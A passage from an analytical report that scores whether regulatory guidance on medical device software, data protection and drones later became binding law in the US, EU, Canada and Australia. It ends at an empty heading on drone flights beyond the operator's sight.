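| Flaws found after sale | Monitor, identify and address them; adopt a disclosure policy (2016) | Submit a plan to do so, including coordinated disclosure |
| List of software components | Not in the 2014 document | Give it to the FDA |
| Passwords, user access, encryption | Detailed advice (2014) | No specific requirement |
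| Devices covered | Devices with software, new (2014) or already on sale (2016) | Devices in new applications that can connect to the internet |

Congress made the guidance's central requests binding, and the statute repeats the verbs "monitor, identify, and address." The engineering advice remained non-binding. The FDA had also asked Congress for security requirements for devices already on sale, but the new duties apply only to companies that submit an application. It wanted users to receive the list of components too, but the statute only requires makers to give it to the agency.

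In the statute, Congress cited the FDA's 2014 guidance by title and ordered the agency to keep reviewing it and update it as appropriate. The current successor is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued in February 2026. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* attributes the latest changes to a new regulation on manufacturing quality. A company therefore has to read the statute to learn its legal duty and the guidance to learn what reviewers expect.

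### Learning algorithms and precertification

Makers can improve machine-learning software by training it on new data, but under the ordinary rules, a change that significantly affects a device's performance needs a new submission. The FDA had allowed several machine-learning products by 2019, but nearly always with "locked" algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until the maker changes them.

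FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper of April 2019, described a way to avoid repeated filings. A maker would submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its first application, setting out the changes it expected to make and how it would retrain, test and release each new version. Once the agency had accepted the plan, the maker could make any change within it and would only have to keep a record. A plan for software that uses skin images to manage the healing of scars could not cover a change to diagnosing melanoma, where errors are far more dangerous.

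The agency also wanted makers to follow good machine-learning practice and to report regularly on how their products performed in real use. It warned that the full scheme "may require additional statutory authority". According to Al-Faruque, Jeff Shuren, who ran the agency's device center, told Congress in the 2022 hearings that he needed flexibility existing law did not give him.

The December 2022 package also contained the change plan. The U.S. Code now lets a maker skip the new filing if a change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The device must remain safe and effective without the change. The provision covers every kind of device, while the 2019 proposal covered only those with learning software. It also requires less than the proposal, because good machine-learning practice and regular performance reports did not become general duties. The FDA may still attach conditions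 on labeling, performance and notification when something goes wrong. In spring 2023, the FDA published draft guidance that drew on comments about the 2019 paper. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

This is another case in which codification lightened the load, although companies get the benefit only if the agency has reviewed the plan first.

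In 2017 the FDA began piloting a more radical idea, precertification, with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. The agency would assess a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", then give its products a lighter review before sale and monitor their performance afterward. The 2019 discussion paper borrowed heavily from this approach. In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot, concluding that it could not run such a program without new legislation. Congress left precertification out of the device package it passed three months later.

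Change plans and precertification both needed legislation from Congress, and the FDA said so each time. One plausible reason for their different outcomes is that precertification would have changed the system more. A change plan covers a particular device, so it fits a system that reviews devices one at a time. The statute has no category for a trustworthy company, and precertification would have moved much of the judgment from the product to the company.

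### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, such as a hospital's own genetic test. These tests are not software, though many need software to interpret the results. They are relevant here because the FDA tried to turn its guidance into law without Congress.

The FDA had long maintained that laboratory-developed tests were devices, but it generally did not enforce the device rules against them. In October 2014 it published draft guidance to phase in enforcement. Laboratories would tell the FDA which tests they offered and report harm to patients, and the riskier tests would need review before sale, starting with those that posed the highest risk. The laboratories' trade association objected that the FDA had no authority over the tests. The FDA decided in late 2016 not to finalize the guidance, and Congress left a bill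 that would have settled the question out of its December 2022 spending package.

The FDA then wrote the rule itself and published the final version in May 2024, adding a phrase to its regulations clarifying that a test counts as a device even when its manufacturer is a laboratory. It planned to introduce the requirements in five stages over four years, beginning with reports of harm and ending with review before sale. The agency said it would exempt tests already in use from most of these requirements, but the rule otherwise kept the main idea of the 2014 draft.

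On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas annulled the rule. He held that the tests were professional services performed by laboratory staff, not manufactured devices, and that Congress had regulated laboratories under a separate law. The government did not appeal, and the FDA restored the old wording in September 2025. The first stage was due five weeks after the ruling, so a laboratory that had ignored the draft since 2014 would not have missed any deadline.

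### Europe

The European Union has no counterpart to the FDA for devices. Makers of most class I devices declare their own compliance with the law, while devices in higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a government has authorized to inspect devices.

The European Commission published guidelines in January 2012 on how the device directive then in force applied to medical software, and revised them in July 2016. Under the guidelines, software that processes data for the medical benefit of an individual patient was generally a device, while software that only stores, transmits or searches data was not. The Court of Justice took the same approach in December 2017, in a case brought by the French device industry. It held that a program that checks a patient's prescriptions for dangerous doses or interactions is a device, even though it never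 touches the body.

By then the EU had adopted the Medical Device Regulation, in April 2017. Its preamble kept the distinction between software with a medical purpose and software for general use or wellbeing, but the classes changed far more. Under the directive, much stand-alone software had been in class I. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The class is IIb if a decision based on the software could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa or higher, and only the remaining software stays in class I.

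A European company that predicted the law from the guidelines would have known whether its product was a device, but would often have underestimated the product's risk class and therefore the need for a notified body. Congress adopted the US regulator's restraint, whereas European legislators overrode much of the restraint in the European guidelines.

The EU has since softened the regulation. It delayed the start by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In 2023 it gave many older devices until the end of 2028 to comply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision that would also relax rule 11 and lower the class of some software. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

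### Scores

| Document | Score | Lag | Effect on makers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft software policy, 1989 | Dropped | – | – | The FDA withdrew it in 2005 |
| US mobile apps guidance, 2013 | Codified | 3 years | Fewer duties | Cures Act, 2016 |
| US cybersecurity guidance, 2014 | Codified | 8 years | More duties | Section 524B, 2022 |
| US laboratory tests draft, 2014 | Codified, rolled back | 10 years | More duties, until a court annulled them | The 2024 rule |
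| US cybersecurity guidance for devices on sale, 2016 | Partly codified | 6 years | More duties | Section 524B, for new applications only |
| US clinical evaluation guidance, 2017 | Dropped | – | – | The FDA withdrew it in 2026 |
| US precertification pilot, 2017 | Dropped | – | – | The FDA ended it in 2022 |
| US learning algorithms paper, 2019 | Partly codified | 3 years | Fewer duties | Change-plan provision, 2022 |
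| EU software guidelines, 2012 and 2016 | Partly codified, rolled back | 5 years | More duties | Medical Device Regulation, 2017 |

Two entries count as guidance only under a loose definition. The FDA never finalized the laboratory draft, and it described the 2019 paper as a request for ideas, not draft guidance. The table includes them because companies treated both as signs of what was coming, but a stricter count would omit them. Both cybersecurity documents correspond to the same statute, so they count as one success.

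The European score is the most debatable. The guidelines are a weak test of prediction because they interpreted a directive that already existed, and anyone who regards the classes as their main content would score them "reversed". The score here gives more weight to which software counts as a device, because the later binding rules kept that part.

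## Data protection

Between 1973 and 1980, governments in the United States, Canada, Australia and Western Europe received much the same short list of principles about personal data. Some made the principles law for everyone who handles such data. The US government made them binding on its own agencies within two years but still has no general law for companies. Because the guidance was so similar, differences between the countries must explain most of the difference in outcome.

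### The American report of 1973

In 1972 the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) appointed a committee to study what computers were doing to the records that organizations keep about people. Most members did not at first see much urgency, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. Their July 1973 report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, set out five principles:

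- No organization may run a system of personal records in secret.
- People must be able to find out what is in their records and how an organization uses it.
- People must be able to stop information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct their records.
- Organizations must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

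The committee wanted Congress to turn these safeguards into a federal "Code of Fair Information Practice" for all automated personal data systems, public or private, with criminal penalties and civil remedies. Until then, it asked the government to apply them by administrative action.

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after Watergate forced President Nixon to resign. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the HEW report among the more significant influences on the Act and matches its provisions to the five principles. Federal agencies must publish a notice of each system of records, let people see their own files, and correct errors. EDP Analyzer (1976), a newsletter for computer managers, reported that people could sue an agency for willful violations. Congress went beyond the committee in one respect by also covering paper records.

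But the Act binds only federal agencies. The original Senate bill also covered companies and state governments, but Congress dropped them and set up a commission to study the private sector. Congress also weakened the third principle by letting an agency share a record without consent for a "routine use" that is compatible with the reason for collecting it. The agency itself publishes the list of routine uses. The committee had proposed a right to refuse to give a Social Security number unless a federal law required it. Congress created a similar right against government bodies, with an exception for older record systems, but not against companies.

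These gaps are still in dispute. On December 3, 2026, Congresswoman April McClain Delaney announced a bill that would let people obtain court orders against improper data sharing (*Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026). The bill responds to the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting operation of the second Trump administration, whose staff obtained records from the Social Security Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and other agencies. McClain Delaney argues that the staff used loopholes in the Act to escape accountability.

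### From European resolutions to the GDPR

In September 1973 the ministers of the Council of Europe, an organization of European states separate from the European Union, adopted a resolution with principles for computerized data banks in the private sector, and a year later a second one for the public sector. Both were recommendations to governments. By 1979 seven members, about a third of the total, had general data protection statutes: Austria, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, Norway, Sweden and West Germany. Sweden had passed its law a few months before the first resolution, so the resolutions cannot have prompted it.

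In France, the trigger was a March 1974 story in *Le Monde* that revealed an official project to link government files through a single identification number. Such linking was also one of the HEW committee's main fears. In January 1978, the French parliament passed a data protection law that covered both government and companies and created an independent regulator.

The Council of Europe then turned its principles into a treaty, Convention 108, which it opened for signature in January 1981. States that ratify the convention must put the principles into their own law. It places no duties on companies and sets no penalty for states that do not comply, so it falls between guidance and a binding rule as this series of cases defines them. It also gave governments a commercial reason to legislate. A party could not normally block data transfers to another party on privacy grounds, but it could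 block transfers to a country without equivalent protection. British businesses worried about losing work that involved foreign data, and Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in 1984 partly so that the United Kingdom could ratify.

The European Commission also relied on the convention at first. In July 1981 it recommended that member states of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, ratify it by the end of 1982, and added that it might propose legislation if they did not within a reasonable time. By 1990 several members, including Italy and Greece, still had no data protection statute. The Commission proposed a directive that year, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in October 1995. According to its preamble, the directive's principles "give substance to and amplify" those of Convention 108.

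The 1981 recommendation is unusual among the documents covered so far because the Commission stated the condition under which it would seek binding law. The condition was met and the Commission followed through, but the process took fourteen years.

Member states wrote different laws under the directive. In April 2016 the EU replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly to companies since May 2018. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

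### The eight OECD principles beside the GDPR

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its privacy guidelines in September 1980. A group of experts led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby wrote them while the Council of Europe was finishing its convention, and each body followed the other's work. The OECD was partly concerned with trade, as its members feared that differing national privacy laws would obstruct the movement of data between countries.

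| OECD principle, 1980 | Counterpart in the GDPR, 2016 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation: collect data within limits, lawfully and fairly, and with the person's knowledge or consent where appropriate | Lawfulness and fairness; data minimization | Grew: a company needs one of six legal grounds for any use and may process only the data it needs |
| Data quality: keep data relevant, accurate, complete and up to date | Accuracy; data minimization | Carried over |
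| Purpose specification: state the purpose no later than the time of collection | Purpose limitation | Carried over |
| Use limitation: no other use without consent or legal authority | Purpose limitation | Carried over, with a more detailed test for new uses |
| Security safeguards: protect data by reasonable means | Integrity and confidentiality | Grew: a company must normally report a risky breach to the regulator within 72 hours |
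| Openness: have a general policy of openness about data practices | Transparency | Grew: a company must give each person a detailed notice |
| Individual participation: let people see their data, challenge them, and have them corrected or erased | A separate chapter of individual rights | Grew: a company normally has one month to answer, and people can also object to some uses |
| Accountability: the organization in control of the data is answerable for compliance | Accountability | Grew: the organization must be able to demonstrate its compliance |

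All eight OECD principles carried over into the GDPR. The GDPR also has a principle with no separate OECD counterpart, storage limitation, which bars companies from keeping data in identifiable form longer than they need it. The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data such as health records and religious beliefs. The OECD's experts had discussed sensitive data but doubted that any list would be valid in every country.

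Little of this was new in 2016. Convention 108 already included the storage limit and the rules on sensitive data, and the 1995 directive required independent regulators and included a right concerning fully automated decisions. The main additions in 2016 were the right to move one's data to another service, mandatory assessments of high-risk uses, a general duty to report breaches, and large fines.

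A company that organized its records around the OECD list in 1980 would therefore have known the main topics of European law 36 years ahead, but it could not have guessed the cost of compliance. As with the American pledge on automatic braking, the guidance predicted what the law would cover much better than how strict it would be.

European lawmakers have also used binding law to produce more soft law. The 1995 directive encouraged industries to write codes of conduct, and the GDPR has two long articles on them. Vander Maelen (2020), in *From opt-in to obligation*, calls this a "hardening" of a soft instrument. Joining a code is voluntary, but a private-sector code needs a monitoring body, which can suspend a company that breaks it. These codes came after the law, so they get no score.

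### Canada's Model Code

When Canada endorsed the OECD guidelines in 1984, it had a privacy statute for its federal government but none for companies. In the early 1990s the Canadian Standards Association brought together businesses, consumer groups and government officials to write a voluntary code, the *Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information*, which became a national standard in 1996. Its ten principles resemble the OECD's eight, but list consent and complaints about compliance separately.

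Parliament passed the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act in April 2000. The Act includes the code's principles almost word for word as Schedule 1 and requires organizations to comply with them. Because the code was a voluntary standard that mixed "shall" and "should", lawmakers added a clause stating that "should" in the schedule marks a recommendation, not an obligation. They also excluded two explanatory notes, on consent and on access, and wrote their own lists of exceptions instead.

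The statute therefore contains both binding rules and guidance, and a reader can tell them apart by the verb. A company that had followed the code since 1996 had relatively little left to do when the Act took effect, in 2001 for federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines and in 2004 for most others.

Three things favored this outcome. The people likely to object to a statute had already negotiated its text. Quebec had passed its own private-sector law in 1993, and national businesses preferred one set of rules to several. The European directive restricted the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which made a statute valuable to Canadian exporters. In December 2001 the European Commission recognized the Canadian law as adequate.

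Parliament kept enforcement light, so Canada's Privacy Commissioner can investigate complaints and make recommendations but cannot order a company to comply. A complainant who wants an order or damages has to go to the Federal Court. Bills introduced in 2020 and 2022 would have replaced these parts of the Act with a stricter law, but neither passed.

The code is a slightly loose fit for the definition of guidance because a private association wrote it. It counts here because federal officials took part and a public corporation, the Standards Council of Canada, approved it as a national standard.

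Australia took a similar path without such a code. Its Privacy Act of 1988 mentions the OECD guidelines in its preamble and at first covered mainly federal agencies. In December 2000, Parliament extended privacy rules to much of the private sector but exempted most small businesses. Australia, Canada and the US all applied the principles to their own agencies first. Canada also extended them to companies in 2000, and the US Federal Trade Commission asked Congress that year to do something similar for websites.

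### American companies and self-regulation

The OECD guidelines asked governments both to "adopt appropriate domestic legislation" and to support self-regulation. The US government endorsed the guidelines and encouraged companies to follow them voluntarily, but Congress passed privacy laws only for particular industries. A 1984 statute, for example, requires cable television companies to tell subscribers what data they collect, let them see and correct the data, limit disclosure, and destroy data they no longer need.

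In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reported to Congress on whether websites followed fair information practices, chiefly notice, choice, access and security. It asked for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one that October. The law requires sites that collect data from children under 13 to notify parents, get their consent, let them see the data, and keep the data secure. These requirements closely match the FTC's four practices.

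For everyone else, the FTC at first preferred to let the industry regulate itself. In early 2000 it surveyed websites. In a random sample, 88% posted some statement about privacy, but only about 20% followed all four practices at least partly. Among the most popular sites, 42% did. In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a general online privacy law.

In October 2001 Timothy Muris, the new chairman appointed by President George W. Bush, withdrew the request, although the survey's findings still stood. Muris argued that it was too soon to write workable legislation and promised to put 50% more resources into enforcing existing law.

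Under existing law, the FTC can sue a company for deception if it breaks a published privacy promise. Companies that publicly adopted the practices recommended in voluntary guidance could therefore be sued for not following them, while companies that promised nothing ran less risk.

Like Canadian companies, American companies faced the European restriction on data transfers, but the US government negotiated a way around it. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement, which the European Commission approved in July 2000, a US company could receive European data if it publicly committed to a set of privacy principles. Europe's top court annulled this arrangement in 2015 and its successor in 2020, and a third followed in 2023. Each one relieved some of the pressure for a US statute. Safe Harbor gets no score below because its principles were a condition for receiving data under European law, not advice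 to American companies in general.

### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

In February 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. Its seven principles were individual control, transparency, respect for context, security, access and accuracy, focused collection, and accountability. The Commerce Department was to convene talks between companies and consumer groups, and the companies were to write codes of conduct applying the principles to particular industries. President Obama also promised to work with Congress to put the principles "into law" (Liu, 2026, *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*).

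Neither half of the plan made much progress. In 2013 the talks produced a short code on privacy notices in phone apps. In June 2015 the main consumer groups walked out of the talks on facial recognition because industry representatives would not accept a general rule requiring people's permission before identifying them.

The administration had released a draft statute that February. It would have made the principles enforceable by the FTC and protected companies that followed an approved code. Industry groups called it an excessive burden on innovation, while consumer advocates said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored it. Republicans had just won control of both chambers, so a bill from a Democratic White House needed enthusiastic allies, and the groups most likely to supply them disliked the draft.

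Liu also argues that the government could press its cybersecurity framework on agencies and contractors because it paid them, but it was not Facebook's customer. This explains why the principles could not spread without a statute, but not why Congress refused to pass one. Canada's government was not the main customer of the companies it regulated either. A better explanation is that the Canadian negotiators agreed on a text before the bill reached Parliament, while the American administration published its text first and then found that neither side wanted it.

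### State laws and the federal bill of 2026

State legislatures filled the gap. California passed the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in June 2018 to head off a stricter ballot measure for which a wealthy campaigner had collected signatures. Two more states followed in 2021, two in 2022, seven in 2023, seven in 2024 and none in 2025, according to *US State Privacy Laws Overview* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Four more passed laws in 2026, and LaCasse's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law* lists Vermont's, signed on June 16, as the latest. Some lists have 24 states because they include Florida, whose law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws*. In Massachusetts, the two chambers passed rival bills by 40 to 0 and 146 to 0, and Advocate News reported that a committee began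 reconciling them in June.

Most of these laws share a model. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes the four newest as generally following Virginia's approach. People can see, correct, delete and move their data, and can opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies need consent to use sensitive data. The laws keep the old principles of access and correction, but mostly replace the rule against using data for a second purpose without consent with a right to opt out.

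Congress has tried three times since 2022 to write a national data privacy law. ITIF, a think tank that favors the newest bill, compares the three bills in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026).

| | American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, correction, deletion, portability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
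| Consent for sensitive data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on collection | Strict | Strict | The looser standard of most state laws |
| Individuals can sue | In some cases | In some cases | No |
| Overrides state privacy laws | With exceptions | With exceptions | Fully |

A House committee approved the 2022 bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The 2024 bill stalled in committee. Representative John Joyce, a Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 22, 2026. The bill came out of a working group that the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had set up in February 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero in *SECURE Data Act*.

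The three bills agree on the rights that go back to 1973 but disagree on enforcement and state powers. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) covered the arguments in June. Republicans wanted one national standard to replace a confusing patchwork of state laws. Democrats objected that the bill would cancel stronger state protections, such as Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data. They also thought its limit on data collection was too weak, because it lets a company collect whatever is reasonably necessary for purposes the company itself discloses. Two Republicans also doubted whether opting out is enough and whether people who click "yes" have really consented.

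The bill would also bring back a provision from the 2015 draft. According to DLA Piper's *Comprehensive federal privacy legislation introduced* (2026), a company that follows a code of conduct under independent oversight would be presumed to comply with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

By September, the privacy association's Washington director had called the likelihood of a law before the end of the year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some earlier bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states refused to give up their own states' laws. Every new state law gives more members of Congress a law to defend, but it also gives companies another reason to want a single standard.

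The federal bill draws on state laws rather than the federal guidance of 2012. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* finds that it mainly follows the framework that most state privacy laws share. In 2026, Virginia's statute would be a better guide to a future US federal privacy law than the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights.

### Scores

| Document | Jurisdiction | Score | Lag | Basis |
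|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEW report, 1973 | United States | Partly codified | 1 year | Privacy Act of 1974, for federal agencies only |
| Council of Europe resolutions, 1973 and 1974 | France | Codified | 4 years | 1978 law |
| Council of Europe resolutions, 1973 and 1974 | United Kingdom | Codified | 11 years | Data Protection Act 1984 |
| OECD guidelines, 1980 | European Union | Codified | 15 years | 1995 directive |
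| OECD guidelines, 1980 | Canada | Codified | 20 years | 2000 statute |
| OECD guidelines, 1980 | Australia | Codified | 20 years | 2000 extension to companies |
| OECD guidelines, 1980 | United States | Partly codified | 4 years | Cable law of 1984, then laws for other industries |
| European Commission recommendation, 1981 | European Union | Codified | 14 years | 1995 directive |
| Model Code, 1996 | Canada | Codified | 4 years | 2000 statute |
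| FTC online privacy practices, 1998, restated in 2000 | United States | Partly codified | Under 1 year | Children's privacy law of 1998 |
| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, 2012 | United States | Dropped | – | It lapsed with the administration that issued it |

The short American lags are misleading. Congress acted quickly each time because the law bound only a small group: federal agencies, cable companies, or websites for children. The HEW committee proposed rules for every automated system, and Congress has not passed a law that broad in the 53 years since. The Canadian and Australian lags are measured to the laws that bound companies. Both countries had bound their own government agencies earlier, Canada within two years of the guidelines and Australia within eight.

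For the European Union, the lag ends with the directive. The directive bound only governments, but it counts as the binding rule because the OECD and the Commission had also addressed their documents to governments.

The eleven rows are not all independent results. The 1995 directive and the Canadian statute each appear twice, and the OECD and Council of Europe texts grew out of the same discussions. The French and British examples also make the resolutions look more effective than they were at first, since about two-thirds of the Council of Europe's members had no general statute in 1979. The HEW report is the most doubtful entry because it openly called for a law. A count limited to documents that governments offered as an alternative to legislation would exclude it.

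## Drones

In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, advised hobbyists to fly model aircraft below 400 feet. Congress made that limit binding on them in 2018. For the previous six years, a statute had barred the FAA from writing almost any rule for hobbyists.

### The 1981 circular and the 2007 notice

The advice comes from FAA's *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981), a one-page "advisory circular", which is the agency's name for guidance to the public. The FAA gave its purpose as encouraging "voluntary compliance" and asked hobbyists to:

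- choose a site well away from populated areas and from noise-sensitive places such as schools and hospitals
- keep spectators away until a test flight has shown that the model is airworthy
- fly no higher than 400 feet
- notify the airport or its control tower when flying within 3 miles of it
- give way to full-scale aircraft and avoid flying near them, with observers to help if possible

Hobbyists could therefore fly near an airport if they told someone there. The height limit was older than the circular. *President's Perspective* (2017), a column in the national hobby association's magazine, *Model Aviation*, traces it to an FAA notice that another modeling magazine printed in 1972.

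By the 2000s some people were flying small unmanned aircraft for money and citing the circular as their permission. The FAA rejected this in February 2007 in *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*, announcing that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority. For hobbyists, that authority was the circular. Government bodies needed a certificate covering their operations. Companies needed an airworthiness certificate, as they would for an airplane, but the FAA was issuing only experimental ones, which did not allow flights for pay, and had granted five.

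The notice therefore amounted to a ban on commercial drones. A hobbyist could fly the same model along the same route without permission. But the FAA also mentioned a review that might lead to a new category for small, slow drones flown within the operator's sight, and said these might not need an airworthiness certificate.

### The Pirker case

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a powered glider weighing less than five pounds around the University of Virginia, filming the campus for a communications firm. The FAA alleged that he flew it under a crane, through a tunnel with moving traffic, and straight at a person on a sidewalk, who had to dodge it. The agency fined him $10,000 under a regulation that forbids operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner". It did not charge him with violating the circular or the 2007 notice, since neither carried a penalty.

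Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties. In March 2014, administrative law judge Patrick Geraghty set the fine aside in *Huerta v. Pirker*. He thought it inconsistent for the FAA to ask modelers for voluntary compliance while claiming that binding regulations had applied to them all along. The agency had also never required them to register their models or get airworthiness certificates. He added that if every object that flies were an "aircraft", the rules would cover paper planes.

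Geraghty also concluded that the 2007 notice was not binding law. If it was a policy statement, as the FAA had described it in the notice, it bound nobody. If the FAA meant it as a rule, the agency had skipped the published proposal and the 30-day wait that rulemaking requires. The FAA told him it was not enforcing the notice, but he was unconvinced because the agency had stressed in its complaint that Pirker was flying for pay, which mattered only under the notice.

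The board reversed him that November in a second order, also titled *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). By law an aircraft is any device used for flight, and the board found nothing in the circular that exempted models from the ban on reckless flying. The FAA's past restraint toward modelers had not changed the law. The board did not decide whether the 2007 notice was valid, and it sent the case back for a hearing on whether the flight was reckless. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting a violation.

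The decision let the FAA punish anyone who flew a drone dangerously. But it did not make the 400-foot limit or the ban on commercial flights enforceable on their own, so it was still unclear whether a careful photographer who ignored both was breaking the law.

### The ban on rules for hobbyists

In February 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to write a rule for small drones. In Section 336 of the same act, it forbade the agency to make any rule about a model aircraft that met five conditions. The owner had to:

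- fly it only for recreation
- follow the safety guidelines of a national hobby organization
- keep its weight to 55 pounds or less, with some exceptions
- give way to manned aircraft
- notify the airport before flying within 5 miles of it

Two of these conditions came from the circular, but Congress widened the distance for notifying an airport from 3 miles to 5 and left out the 400-foot limit. The FAA canceled the circular in October 2014 because the statute had superseded it, according to the cancellation memo in sUAS News' *AC 91-57 (Cancelled)* (2014). The FAA issued a successor, *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (2015), in September 2015.

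Meanwhile drones had become cheap and popular. The FAA counted 238 pilot sightings of drones in all of 2014 and more than 650 by early August 2015. That December it required owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register for a $5 fee and mark their aircraft with a number. People who did not register risked fines and up to three years in prison. About 760,000 hobbyists signed up, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*.

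John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, represented himself in a challenge to the registration rule and won in May 2017. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, Judge Kavanaugh (2017) wrote that Section 336 plainly barred the rule. The FAA had argued that an old statute already required owners to register every aircraft, and that the agency was only ending its policy of not enforcing this requirement against modelers. The court disagreed because the agency had never before read the statute that way and was imposing new duties on modelers.

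Taylor also challenged the 2015 circular. Although it was labeled advisory, the FAA wrote in it that model aircraft "must not operate" in the restricted zone around Washington without authorization. Taylor argued that this too was a forbidden rule. He had not known about the circular until the FAA publicized it, and he missed the 60-day deadline for challenging an FAA order. The court therefore never decided the point, and the circular stayed in place.

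Congress restored the registration rule in December 2017 through a clause in the annual defense act.

In *Pirker*, the FAA could still enforce a general regulation after decades of voluntary guidance. But the guidance had created no duties of its own, and opponents could cite the FAA's years of relying on it as evidence that no duties existed. The FAA was more constrained in *Taylor* because Congress had by then written the agency's restraint toward hobbyists into law, so the FAA no longer had the power to regulate them when it changed its mind. Congress later did the same with the FDA's restraint toward low-risk health apps.

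### What the circular's advice became

In June 2016 the FAA issued Part 107, the rule for small drones that Congress had ordered in 2012. It covers drones under 55 pounds, mainly those that people fly for work. The operator must pass a test to get a pilot certificate, and must keep the drone in sight, fly it no higher than 400 feet and give way to other aircraft. The drone does not need an airworthiness certificate. The FAA thus created the category it had mentioned in 2007 and dropped its demand that companies certify small drones like airplanes.

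Part 107 also applied to hobbyists who did not meet all five conditions. Taylor sued again and lost in July 2018. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Chief Judge Garland (2018) held that the FAA had only repeated Congress's conditions and had put no new burden on hobbyists who met them.

Three months later Congress repealed Section 336. Its replacement, the U.S. Code's *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft* (2020), lets people fly for fun without a pilot certificate if they meet a longer list of conditions. A hobbyist who violates a condition loses the exception, falls under Part 107, and can be fined up to $75,000 per violation, the maximum since 2024.

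| Advice in 1981 | Rule for hobbyists since 2018 |
|---|---|
| Fly no higher than 400 feet | Binding in uncontrolled airspace |
| Notify airports within 3 miles | Pilots need authorization in controlled airspace, and owe no notice elsewhere |
| Give way to full-scale aircraft | Binding |
| Use observers if possible | The pilot, or an observer beside the pilot, must keep the drone in sight |
| Choose a site away from people and noise-sensitive places | No direct requirement |
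| Keep spectators away until a test flight | No direct requirement |

The advice on avoiding collisions in the air became law, sometimes in a stricter form. The airport rule is stricter near large airports but looser near many small ones, which often lie in uncontrolled airspace. The advice on protecting people on the ground did not become a separate rule, but it applies indirectly because hobbyists must follow the safety guidelines of a recognized organization, which usually cover flying near people. The FAA now uses the latest version of the circular to tell organizations how to become recognized.

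The 2018 act also imposed duties that the circular did not mention. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Understanding the Requirements for Recreational Flyers* lists a safety test, registration, and compliance with the remote identification rule. That rule, which the FAA issued in January 2021, requires most drones to broadcast an identification number, their position and altitude, and the location of the operator or takeoff point, so that police can trace them. Operators had to comply from September 2023, though the FAA did not enforce the rule until March 2024.

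Soon after the 2017 ruling, the commentary *FAA’s Model Aircraft Registration Rule Doesn’t Fly with the D.C. Circuit* suggested that the decision would hinder remote identification and might push Congress to change the law. Congress did so within 17 months. An identification system that exempted most hobbyists would have been little use to police, who cannot tell from the ground why someone is flying a drone.

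### Privacy practices without a successor

Drones with cameras raise privacy problems as well as safety ones, but the federal government has left privacy almost entirely to guidance. In May 2016 the Commerce Department agency that had run the failed talks on facial recognition published voluntary best practices for drones. Supporters included Amazon and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Operators who follow the practices give people notice when practical, avoid deliberately recording them where they expect privacy, limit how long they keep the data and whom they share it with, and keep it secure.

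The FAA issued Part 107 a month later and left privacy out, saying its job was safety. A privacy group sued, but a court dismissed the case in 2018 because the group had not shown that the omission harmed it or its members.

The 2018 act comes closest to being a binding successor to the 2016 practices. Congress declared in the act that drone operators should respect privacy, and made it an unfair and deceptive practice for a commercial operator to violate its own privacy policy. The act did not require operators to have a policy, so an operator that publishes none runs less risk, as with websites. Many states have passed laws against spying with drones, but none of the 2016 practices has become a federal requirement.

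### Flights beyond the operator's sight

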